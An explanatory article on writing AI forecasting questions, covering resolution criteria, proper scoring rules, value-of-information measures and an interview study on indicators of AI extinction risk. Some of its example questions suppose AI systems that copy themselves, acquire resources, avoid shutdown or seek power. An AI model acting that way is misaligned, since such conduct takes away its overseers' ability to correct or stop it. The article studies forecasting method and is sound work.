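# Writing forecasting questions that are informative about where AI is heading

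## What a forecasting question is, and why AI makes it hard to write

A forecasting question asks for a probability, a number or a date that people can check later. Researchers, governments and companies put such questions to groups of forecasters and compare the answers with what happened. The method has spread in artificial intelligence because much of the debate there is about the future, but few of the claims are specific enough to be proven wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) opens with the complaint that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts".

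In forecasting, a question's resolution is the act of declaring its answer, and its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding that answer. Turning a vague idea into a question with such rules is called operationalization, and it takes longer than most people expect.

### The parts of a question

In 2023, the public forecasting website Metaculus asked whether an AI system would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems before July 2025. The deadline is part of the claim. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering $1 million for a correct solution to any of them. When the question opened, mathematicians considered one of them solved.

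Most people read the title, but the criteria decide the answer. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, and its staff follow them as written wherever they can, even if the background notes beside them conflict. The title and criteria can also disagree. Another site, Manifold, has a nearly identical version of the question, *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, with "by June 2025" in its title. A hurried reader could take that to mean before 1 June, but the criteria allow until the end of the month. They also list the six remaining problems incorrectly, omitting P versus NP (whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) and including "the Diophantine Equation" instead. If an AI system had settled P versus NP in time, the answer would have been yes according to the title but no according to the list. None did,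 so the error didn't affect the answer.

A question also needs a resolution source, which is the publication, dataset or person used to settle it. For a Millennium problem the Clay Institute is the natural choice, but mathematicians might accept a proof well before a prize committee does, so a careful writer would pick one or the other in advance. A source clause can be very exact. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* uses the "Score" column in one tab of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks AI models by users' votes. The score is read with one display option switched off, and a model has until 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 31 December 2026 to reach the stated score. The question stays open if the site is temporarily down and resolves to No if the site is permanently gone.

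A question also has several dates. Metaculus opened its Millennium question to forecasts on 20 June 2023 and closed it on 30 June 2025, after 87 people had taken part. It resolved the question as No on 22 July. Such a gap is normal because somebody has to check the evidence. The date in the question's text is binding, while the resolution date in the site's listings is often only an estimate.

The last part is the answer type. The Millennium question has a yes-or-no answer. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asks for a number, the best score any AI system would reach on a collection of competition mathematics problems by 2025. The answer was 0.948 and the crowd's last forecast was 0.95, but by then the answer was nearly known, so the match doesn't show that forecasters foresaw it in 2021. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine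 the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024), another question about the Millennium problems, asks for a date. For numbers and dates, forecasters usually give a probability distribution over the possible answers. When 18 people had answered the date question, their combined forecast had its midpoint in August 2035, with 26.8% of the probability before 2030 and 6.7% after 2070.

Some questions end without an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question no longer fits them. Metaculus annulled one of the four parts of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which covered the period to September 2026. That part was about the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test made of unpublished mathematics problems. A plausible cause is that the test changed, since Epoch AI, the research organisation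 that makes it, now labels that version *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

### Probabilities, and how to score them

A forecaster who gives 20% to an event expects about one in five such events to happen. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether that forecast was right, so forecasting sites keep score over many questions. The scoring rule has to reward people for reporting what they believe, and some rules that look reasonable instead reward them for reporting something else.

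Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example with a fair die. Suppose the question is whether the next roll will be a six, and a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. The honest answer, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% earns 0.80, so forecasters score better under this rule if they exaggerate.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, removes the temptation. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared distance between forecast and outcome:

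Brier score = (q − o)²

Here q is the reported probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who believes that an AI system has a 20% chance of passing some test this year. If she reports 20%, she will score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it passes and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it fails. By her own lights, the score to expect is

0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

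If she reports 5% instead, to look decisive, the same sum is 0.2 × 0.9025 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.1825, which is worse. Reporting 50% to be safe gives 0.25, which is worse still. In general, someone who believes p and reports q should expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects the forecaster's uncertainty and doesn't depend on what she reports. The second is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

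Metaculus bases its scores on a different proper rule, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The choice matters for rare events, which are the subject of many of the AI questions that worry people most. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9.

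### Where people ask these questions

Metaculus collects probabilities directly and combines them, giving recent forecasts more weight. On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. A share that pays $1 and sells for 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Manifold runs such markets in play money and Polymarket in real money. The amounts traded on AI questions can be small. At one count, Polymarket's Arena question had drawn about $89,000 of trading from 378 traders, which is a small group to rely on for a forecast.

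Some panels and surveys question a selected group of people. Murphy and colleagues work at or with the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each month, LEAP puts questions to 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, as well as to members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in past forecasting tournaments. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons, which a market price does not provide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (being influenced by the first number seen) as weaknesses of surveys. Surveying the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, at least helps to distinguish real changes of mind from noise.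 Other surveys are open to anyone, such as the one in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### Resolvable is one thing, relevant another

People must be able to settle a good question without dispute, and the answer must change how a reasonable person thinks about where AI is going. These two requirements often conflict.

Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* does very well on the first. Traders can read the winner off the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and the rules for ties leave little room for dispute. As a last resort, they use alphabetical order, which would put Google ahead of xAI. But the question reduces "best AI model" to "first in a ranking of users' votes on one day", and in a close year alphabetical order could determine the winner. The result would tell readers little about whether AI will transform the economy or escape control.

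Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* cite "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as something that would be great to know but that works poorly as a standalone question, because it is unclear how anyone would define a goal or tell one kind of AI goal from another. Two observers could watch the same system for a year and disagree about whether it had exhibited such a goal.

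Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly have a debatable link to anything important. They advise asking a portfolio of questions, some strong on rigor and others on relevance. That seems right, but a portfolio of only trivial and unanswerable questions would help nobody, so the writer still has to look for questions that are reasonably strong on both.

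A question's relevance also depends on who is asking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people can expect the same scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and still disagree about when machines will match humans, because one of them thinks the scores are a poor guide. Similarly, when the AI Futures Project reviewed the previous round of its survey, it found that forecasters who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. A year of cleanly resolved questions had done little to show which group was right. Forecasters can quantify how much a question's answer would change beliefs, which is called its value of information.

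### What is special about AI

People who write questions about elections or inflation face some of these problems too. AI adds four that are either unique to it or unusually bad.

Key terms have no agreed meaning. "Artificial general intelligence" is the best-known example, but everyday phrases can be ambiguous too. When readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed a question about an "AI created song" reaching the charts, one asked whether it covered a song written by a human but sung by an AI voice, or one with AI lyrics that people had rewritten and sung. That reader's probability estimate ranged from about 5% to 80% depending on the judging criteria.

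AI progress can overtake a test within months. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI systems by how long the software tasks they can complete take human experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that when a LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. When test makers respond by revising their tests, question writers have to decide which version counts. Murphy and colleagues' FrontierMath question falls back on the original problems of April 2025, while Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* moves to the updated set if its difficulty is comparable.

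Some of the facts needed to resolve a question are known only inside companies. *Long list of AI questions* includes one about the gap between the first AI that could automate 65% of current labour and the release of an equally capable free, open-source program. That gap begins when a developer's own staff first have such a system, which may be long before outsiders hear of it. Even public scores can be hard to check. Most FrontierMath problems are private, and Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI, which funded the test, has exclusive access to some of them.

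Finally, the same headline can describe different events. "AI solves Millennium Prize Problem" could mean that a machine worked alone or that a mathematician steered an AI system to the proof. The date question from 2024 requires the system to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. LEAP's version also counts an AI that "substantially assists", and in 2025 its median expert gave that version a 60% chance by 2040. A reader who compares the two forecasts without checking the criteria could miss this difference.

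### An early attempt at a shared vocabulary

In 2019 a small company called Parallel tried to deal with the first of these difficulties for all question writers. *The AI Forecasting Dictionary*, which Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber created with Metaculus users, was a free set of definitions that writers could cite instead of inventing their own. Writers would add a tag with the version number, such as "ai-dict-v2", so that later improvements to a definition could not change the question earlier forecasters had answered. *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, by Terraform and Goldhaber, sets out the wider project, which also included a council of AI researchers to judge hard cases and a database of 76 questions.

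Under one entry, a job counts as automatable if a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee, with six months of training or less, at up to 10,000 times that employee's cost. The definition covers what is technically possible, regardless of whether any employer would pay for it. Parallel sought only definitions that picked out some natural category and warnings where usage was split, not a consensus among AI researchers. Even "deep learning" is labeled "Disputed / Unclear".

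Parallel's *Dictionary v0.3.0*, still listed as the latest release on the project's home page, has 24 terms. Artificial general intelligence is not among them, although one entry refers to that term "as defined above".

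## Measuring how much an answer would change beliefs

A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will be able to do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028 can look for an earlier event that would give her evidence about the answer. The question she cares about is the ultimate question, U, and the question about the earlier event is an indicator question, C, which some authors call a crux. The value of information (VOI) of C is how much she expects its answer to reduce her uncertainty about U. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used VOI to rank questions about the risk of human extinction from AI, and *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used it to grade questions that language models had written.

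The calculation requires four probabilities. P(U) is her current probability that the ultimate question will resolve yes, and P(C) is her current probability that the indicator question will. P(U|C) is the probability she would give U if the indicator question resolved yes, and P(U|not C) is the probability she would give U if it resolved no.

### Uncertainty before and after

VOI starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is

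H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The unit is the bit. Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 50%. It falls to 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%, and it reaches zero when the forecaster is certain. VOI is her entropy now, minus the entropy she expects to have left once she knows the answer to C:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U|C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))

Suppose she gives U, "AI can do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028", a probability of 40% and is considering three indicator questions, all of which resolve at the end of 2027. The replication question is whether an independent test will show that AI agents can reproduce most of a year's leading machine-learning papers without help. The layoffs question is whether a leading AI company will lay off most of its researchers because AI does their work. The benchmark question is whether the record score on a well-known test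 of research skill will rise again. The questions and all the probabilities are invented.

| Indicator question | P(C) | P(U) if yes | P(U) if no | VOI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Layoffs | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.389 | 0.020 |
| Benchmark | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.012 |

For the replication question, her current entropy is H(0.40) = 0.971 bits. A yes would move her to 60%, where entropy is also 0.971 bits, and a no would move her to 20%, where it is 0.722 bits. She thinks the two answers are equally likely, so her expected entropy after learning the answer is 0.5 × 0.971 + 0.5 × 0.722 = 0.846 bits, a reduction of 0.125 bits.

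A yes on the layoffs question would move her much further, from 40% to 95%. But she gives it only a 2% chance, and the far more likely no would take her from 40% to 38.9%, so she would probably wait a year and learn almost nothing. For this question to be as informative as the replication question, she would have to think the layoffs were about 11% likely, assuming a yes would still take her to 95%. On the benchmark question, she already expects the record to rise, so a yes would hardly change her belief, and a no, which would surprise her, has only a 10% chance.

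### Two other routes to the same number

VOI is equal to a quantity that statisticians call the mutual information of U and C. It compares how often the two events go together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

I(U; C) = sum of P(u, c) × log₂ [P(u, c) / (P(u) × P(c))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of answers. On the replication question, the forecaster gives a 30% chance to both events happening, 10% to U alone, 20% to C alone and 40% to neither. If the events were unrelated, those figures would be 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. Putting both sets into the formula gives 0.125 bits again. Since the formula treats U and C alike, she would learn as much about C from U as about U from C.

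The second route goes through the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new probability p′ is from an old one p:

KL(p′ ‖ p) = p′ log₂ (p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂ [(1 − p′) / (1 − p)]

It is zero if the probability hasn't changed and positive otherwise. VOI is the KL divergence she expects:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U))

A yes on the replication question is worth 0.117 bits and a no is worth 0.132, for an average of 0.125. This version also links VOI to the logarithmic scoring rule, because if the new probability is right, the KL divergence is the improvement in log score she should expect from switching to it.

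The proof that all three are equal starts with the mutual information formula. Since P(u, c) = P(c) × P(u|c), the fraction inside the formula simplifies to P(u|c) / P(u). Grouping the terms by the answer to C then gives the expected KL divergence. Splitting each logarithm into log P(u|c) − log P(u) gives the expected drop in entropy. The parts with P(u|c) add up to minus the entropy she expects to have left. The parts with P(u) add up to her current entropy, because her possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must average to her current one.

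The two measures agree only on that average. A yes on the replication question moves her from 40% to 60%, where her entropy is the same, so by the entropy measure she has learned nothing, although the KL divergence is 0.117 bits. Dai and colleagues give a starker example, in which someone is 90% sure that a candidate will win an election until a scandal lowers the figure to 50%. Entropy rises by 0.531 bits, so by that measure the person has lost information, while the KL divergence is 0.737 bits. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues treat the two quantities as equivalent for a single answer, which is a slip, though it doesn't affect VOI itself. The KL divergence is the right measure of how much one particular answer taught someone.

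The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, but it can cause confusion when people compare figures. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) includes a short program for calculating mutual information. The program's notes give the unit as bits, but the code uses base-10 logarithms, so its results are about 0.3 times the value in bits.

### Likelihood ratios and percentage points

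Other measures of a question's usefulness are older and simpler. Dai and colleagues cite a 2005 survey by Jonathan Nelson, which showed that the main ones can rank the same questions differently. The invented questions show it too:

| Indicator question | VOI (bits) | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Expected change in P(U), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | 0.125 | 2.25 | 20 |
| Layoffs | 0.020 | 28.5 | 2.2 |
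| Benchmark | 0.012 | 1.09 | 3.6 |

The likelihood ratio of a yes is the probability of seeing C if U is true, divided by the probability of seeing C if U is false. Multiplying the odds of U by this ratio gives the new odds, so it is the right measure to use once the answer is known. Two people with very different views of U can use the same ratio if they agree on how strongly C points to U. But the ratio is a misleading guide to which question to ask, because it doesn't account for how likely C is. By this measure, the layoffs question is more than twelve times as good as the replication question.

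The expected change in P(U) accounts for how likely each answer is. It is also the easiest measure to explain, because most people understand percentage points. Its weakness is that it treats all percentage points alike. A move from 50% to 51% counts the same as a move from 0.1% to 1.1%, although the second makes the event eleven times as likely and is about 80 times larger in KL divergence. This matters for catastrophes, where many forecasters start with probabilities near zero. It also explains why the benchmark question scores higher than the layoffs question on percentage points but lower on VOI, which gives more weight to rare, large changes in belief.

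The change in percentage points is sometimes a better measure than VOI. For example, an insurer who must pay $100 million if U happens would expect to pay $1 million more after either of those moves. People who prefer the Brier score can use the expected squared change in probability, which is the expected improvement in Brier score from learning the answer. It ranks the three invented questions in the same order as VOI.

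### Comparing people who start in different places

No question can tell a forecaster more about U than the answer to U, which would remove all her uncertainty. The maximum VOI is therefore H(P(U)), and dividing by it gives the percentage of maximum VOI:

Percentage of maximum VOI = 100 × VOI / H(P(U))

The replication question scores 12.8%, the layoffs question 2.1% and the benchmark question 1.2%. All three scores have the same divisor, so their order doesn't change. The percentage becomes useful when the forecasters differ.

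In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The researchers described a typical case for each side to show what a fairly good indicator looked like. In each case, the question has a 20% chance of a yes. A worried forecaster who starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no. A sceptic who starts at 1% would rise to 3.37% after a yes and fall to 0.41% after a no.

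The worried forecaster's question scores about 0.042 bits, nearly six times the sceptic's score of about 0.0075. But the sceptic had little uncertainty to remove. As a percentage of the maximum possible score for each forecaster, his question does better, at about 9% compared with about 5%.

A sceptic can have a low VOI without being stubborn. Her possible future probabilities must average to her present one, so if she is at 0.1%, she can't consistently expect a better than 10% chance of ever going above 1%. In a more extreme example from McCaslin and colleagues, a man who gives extinction one chance in a million can have at most one chance in a thousand of ever learning something that would bring him up to 0.1%. The percentage corrects for this but hides how small the VOI is in absolute terms, so a writer comparing questions across people should report both figures.

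### Questions that would settle a disagreement

VOI is about one person's beliefs. When two people disagree about U, it may be more interesting to measure how much closer together an answer would bring them. The value of discrimination (VOD) is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning C.

The calculation measures disagreement by using the KL divergence in both directions. If one person gives U a probability of a and the other gives it b, then

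D(a, b) = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a) = (a − b) × [log₂ (a / (1 − a)) − log₂ (b / (1 − b))]

The appendix by McCaslin and colleagues explains the two halves: what the first person would gain in log score by adopting the second's view if the second were right, and the same with the roles exchanged. Nobody knows who is right, so both count. The formula for VOD is then

VOD = D now − P*(C) × D if C − P*(not C) × D if not C

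P*(C) is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, and the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds. Take an invented pair, Ana and Ben:

| | P(U) | P(C) | P(U) if yes | P(U) if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.025 |

Their disagreement now is 0.4 × log₂ 9 = 1.268 bits. A yes would reduce it to 0.542 bits and a no to 1.117. Ana's odds on C are 1 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 4. The geometric mean of their odds is √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of one third. The expected disagreement after the answer is therefore 0.542/3 + 1.117 × 2/3 = 0.926 bits, and VOD is 1.268 − 0.926 = 0.342 bits. The percentage of maximum VOD is 0.342/1.268, so the answer should remove about 27% of their disagreement.

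The result depends on the compromise probability used for C. It would be 35% with Ana's own probability and 21% with Ben's. The geometric mean of odds is convenient because the pooled chances of a yes and a no still add up to 100%, but that doesn't make the pooled figure the true probability.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate VOD with a more extreme pair. Alice is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming and gives a 60% chance of doom whether it comes or not. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance. He puts the chance of doom at 1% overall, but at 60% if AGI arrives. With base-10 logarithms, the formula above gives an initial disagreement of 1.28, matching the researchers' figure. Learning whether AGI arrives should remove about 40% of that disagreement. Alice would learn nothing about doom from the answer, so its VOI for her is zero. A question that is useless to one person can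 still be good for the pair, because the answer would show whether the other person should change their forecast.

VOD can also be negative. Suppose two forecasters both put U at 40% and give a strict AI law a 50% chance of passing. One thinks the law would slow research, so she would drop to 20% if it passed and rise to 60% if it didn't. The other thinks governments would pass it only if they had seen alarming progress, so he would rise to 60% if it passed and drop to 20% if it didn't. Either answer would leave them 40 points apart. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question like this a divergent crux, and one that brings forecasts closer together a convergent crux. A divergent crux won't settle an argument, but it can reveal that two people have reached the same number for incompatible reasons.

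Large convergent cruxes were hard to find. The best in the 2023 exercise was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Most of the disagreement was about things that no single question resolving by 2030 would address.

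### Whose probabilities, and how reliable

A question's VOI depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it, and the difference can be large, as with the METR question. The median worried participant gave a 25% chance that the evaluators would find those abilities, and the median sceptic gave 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the sceptics expected to learn, then repeated the calculation with the worried group's probabilities for C and the sceptics' conditional beliefs about U. The median VOI rose about 120-fold, and the question went from eighth place to second. If the worried group's probabilities for C were right, the sceptics had greatly underestimated how much the answer would change their beliefs on average.

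Averaging can hide such differences or create false ones. In the example of the AI law, each forecaster has a VOI of 0.125 bits. If we average their beliefs first, their opposite reactions cancel out, so the group's forecast is 40% either way and its VOI is zero. Researchers should therefore calculate VOI for each person and then combine the results. With few people, the ranking of questions may still depend heavily on who took part. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled their eleven sceptics, the sixth-ranked question, about US regulation of AI, ranked above the seventh in only about half of the samples.

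The VOI of a question about an unlikely event is especially sensitive to errors in the event's estimated probability. If the imaginary forecaster had put the layoffs at 5% instead of 2%, and kept her estimates of 40% and 95%, the question's VOI would have risen from 0.020 to 0.053 bits. Few people can confidently tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance, so the rank of a question about a dramatic but unlikely event is not very reliable.

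The four probabilities also have to fit together:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

People who give these four probabilities one at a time can easily break this rule. Someone who says 40% for U, 50% for C and 85% for U given C has implied a 42.5% chance that both happen. That is more than the 40% they gave for U, so the probability of U without C would have to be negative. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the first three numbers and derived the fourth. After giving participants a chance to revise, they discarded 6 impossible sets out of 647, along with 7 that implied a fourth probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Few sets failed, but the check catches only gross errors, so a smaller mistake in any of the three answers can distort the fourth without being detected.

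Molly prefers to treat an inconsistency in an expert's probabilities as a discovery about what the expert believes. In her example, an expert starts with 10% for U, thinks through a related event C, and finds that the resulting probabilities imply 13%. That is a good reason to ask for all four numbers, but the expert should settle on one P(U) before calculating VOI. Suppose C has a 50% chance, and U has a 20% chance if C happens and a 6% chance if it doesn't. With the old 10%, the entropy formula gives −0.056 bits, which is impossible because a true VOI can't be negative, and the KL formula gives 0.039. With the corrected 13%, both give 0.033.

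Even when people give consistent conditional probabilities, they may be imagining different events. If the condition is that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic pictures something that barely meets the wording. The probabilities are also hard to check against reality, because only one answer to C ever happens and nobody sees what people would have believed after the other. Dai and colleagues therefore use market prices to estimate VOI as an average over many questions rather than for each question separately.

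C can have a high VOI without causing U, and McCaslin and colleagues allowed links of any kind in their study. Among the sceptics in the 2023 exercise, the top-ranked question was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Superforecasters' opinions don't make AI more dangerous, so Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that the sceptics trusted these forecasters and expected a change in their views to reflect important new evidence. If campaigners set out to persuade superforecasters, their opinions could shift with no change in the risk, and the question would lose its value as an indicator.

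### When an informative answer changes no decision

In decision theory, the value of information originally meant how much better a decision would be if the person making it learned something first. The version measured in bits is the special case where only a log score is at stake. The same questions can rank quite differently for someone with a real decision to make.

Suppose a foundation shares the imaginary forecaster's beliefs and is considering a programme to prepare for automated AI research. The programme costs $7 million and will be worth $10 million if U happens and nothing if it doesn't, so funding it makes sense only if U is more than 70% likely. The foundation currently puts U at 40%, so it declines. The replication question has by far the highest VOI, but its answer would move the foundation to either 60% or 20%. The foundation would decline in both cases, so the answer is worth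 nothing for this decision. A yes on the layoffs question would move the foundation to 95%, where the programme has an expected profit of $2.5 million. Since the chance of a yes is 2%, knowing the answer in advance is worth $50,000.

If the programme cost $5 million, the threshold would be 50% and the order of the questions would change. The replication question would be worth $500,000 to the foundation and the layoffs question $90,000. The benchmark question would be worth nothing at either price.

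McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an indicator matters for policy in proportion to how strongly it bears on the outcome and how likely people are to observe it. This is a reasonable starting point when you don't yet know which decisions the forecasts will inform, but it can favor the wrong question once there is a known threshold for action. It therefore makes sense to keep a separate list of what Rosenberg and colleagues call red flags, events that would change beliefs greatly but probably won't happen. They score poorly on VOI, but a government may still want to monitor them and have a plan ready.

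VOI also doesn't account for when the answer arrives. A question that repeats U with a slightly earlier deadline can score close to 100% but resolve only slightly before U. Molly bans indicators that share their measurement criteria with the ultimate question, which removes the most obvious cases. The date still has to be checked separately, because a foundation that must commit its money by June 2027 can't use an answer that arrives that December.

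## Getting candidate questions from experts

VOI can rank questions only after somebody has thought of them. One way to find candidates is to ask experts what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a structured interview for this and tested it between May 2022 and October 2023. McCaslin and colleagues, who ran the test, call the method conditional trees because each interview produces a branching diagram. The diagram starts with the expert's current probability for the ultimate question. Each branch shows an event that could happen before that question resolves, and how the probability would change if the event happened.

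### The interview

The ultimate question in the study was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. Each interview took about an hour, with one interviewer and one interviewee, and went roughly like this:

1. State U and explain the diagram, in ten minutes or less. The interviewee doesn't need the finer points of probability theory.
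2. Ask for P(U). The interviewer can call it a rough figure but should insist on a single number. "Very likely, if we do nothing from now on" won't do, because it assumes that nobody will respond.
3. Ask what will push that probability up or down over the next few decades. The answers help the interviewer follow what comes later, and provide something to go back to if ideas run out.
4. Pick a date, such as 2030, and ask which events by then would raise P(U) the most. Each must be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's own judgement. After five or ten minutes, read the list back and ask for the best one. Combining several with "and" or "or" is fine.
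5. Ask for P(U|C), the probability of U if that event happens, and add it to the diagram on a shared screen.
6. Repeat for one or two later dates, usually supposing that the earlier event has happened.

If somebody already thought extinction very likely, the interviewer sometimes asked for events that would lower the risk instead.

The interviewers did not ask for P(C), the probability of the chosen event, and McCaslin and colleagues now think they should have. Suppose an expert puts U at 10% and says that some event would double it, which is close to the average increase in the interviews. If the event has a 10% chance of happening, its VOI is 0.007 bits. If it has a 40% chance, the VOI is 0.054 bits, about seven times as much. An interviewer who knows only that the risk would double can't distinguish between these two cases.

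The 10% floor may also have been too low. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, and the researchers worry that stating a minimum encourages people to aim for it, when more likely events might make better questions. The default dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070 were too late for people who expected rapid progress, so the interviewers began letting interviewees choose their own. Interviews often ran out of time, and the researchers think it might be worth dropping the third date to save 10 to 15 minutes. They are still unsure whether to start from the earliest date or work backwards from the latest. The two orders would probably produce different ideas.

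### From an idea to a question

A team of eight, rather than the experts, wrote the final questions from the interview notes. Few of the experts had much practice writing questions, and an hour with an expert is too valuable to spend on resolution criteria. For each idea, one person drafted several versions, colleagues looked for outcomes that would lead to the wrong answer, and the interviewer made the final decision. The writers also moved thresholds or removed conditions when one answer looked almost certain.

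One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI leaves many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some area of administration. The finished question resolves yes if AI systems do any of five things by 2030. Two of these are keeping at least 1% of a country's population from a significant part of their money for a year and stopping at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The other three cover travel, internet access, and housing or jobs.

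The expert had also specified that society would respond badly, but the finished lockout question leaves this out, so anyone who rates it has to guess the response. That guess may affect the rating. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why experts thought the event would make extinction more likely, when a scare could also push governments to act. The researchers replied that very few experts had rated the question. They added that in a related project, worried participants had expected a series of escalating AI disasters to lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

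### How the questions scored

The 24 interviews, 21 with experts and three with superforecasters, produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical that AI would cause extinction, first rated the questions quickly, spending about a minute on each. The researchers then made a shortlist and asked them to spend about 20 minutes on each question. Seven or eight superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten from Metaculus and Manifold, which the researchers had chosen mainly for their large numbers of users. A separate group of 11 worried experts rated some of the same questions, with four to six experts rating each one.

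These are some of the average scores, as percentages of maximum VOI:

| Indicator question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts see no effective response | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
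| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts expect extinction-level pathogens to become feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet (platform question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Machines match human intelligence (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
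| AI systems do a large share of companies' purchasing | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and raters, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

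The experts also raised subjects that were mostly missing from the platforms. About 20% of the topic labels researchers gave the interview questions were for harms from AI, compared with 7% for the platform questions. One of the researchers also compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) with the questions already on the platforms, and found that existing questions fully or mostly covered only two of them.

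As McCaslin and colleagues say themselves, it isn't surprising that questions written to be informative about extinction beat questions that people had found fun to forecast. One of the popular questions, about AI-made films, scored 0.00%. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the interviews. For that, the study would have needed a third set of questions, written by people who were also aiming for a high VOI but had not interviewed anyone.

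### How far to trust the scores

Despite the ninefold difference, even the higher scores were small. The lockout question had the highest score of any question resolving by 2030, but the superforecasters expected its answer to remove less than 4% of their uncertainty about extinction.

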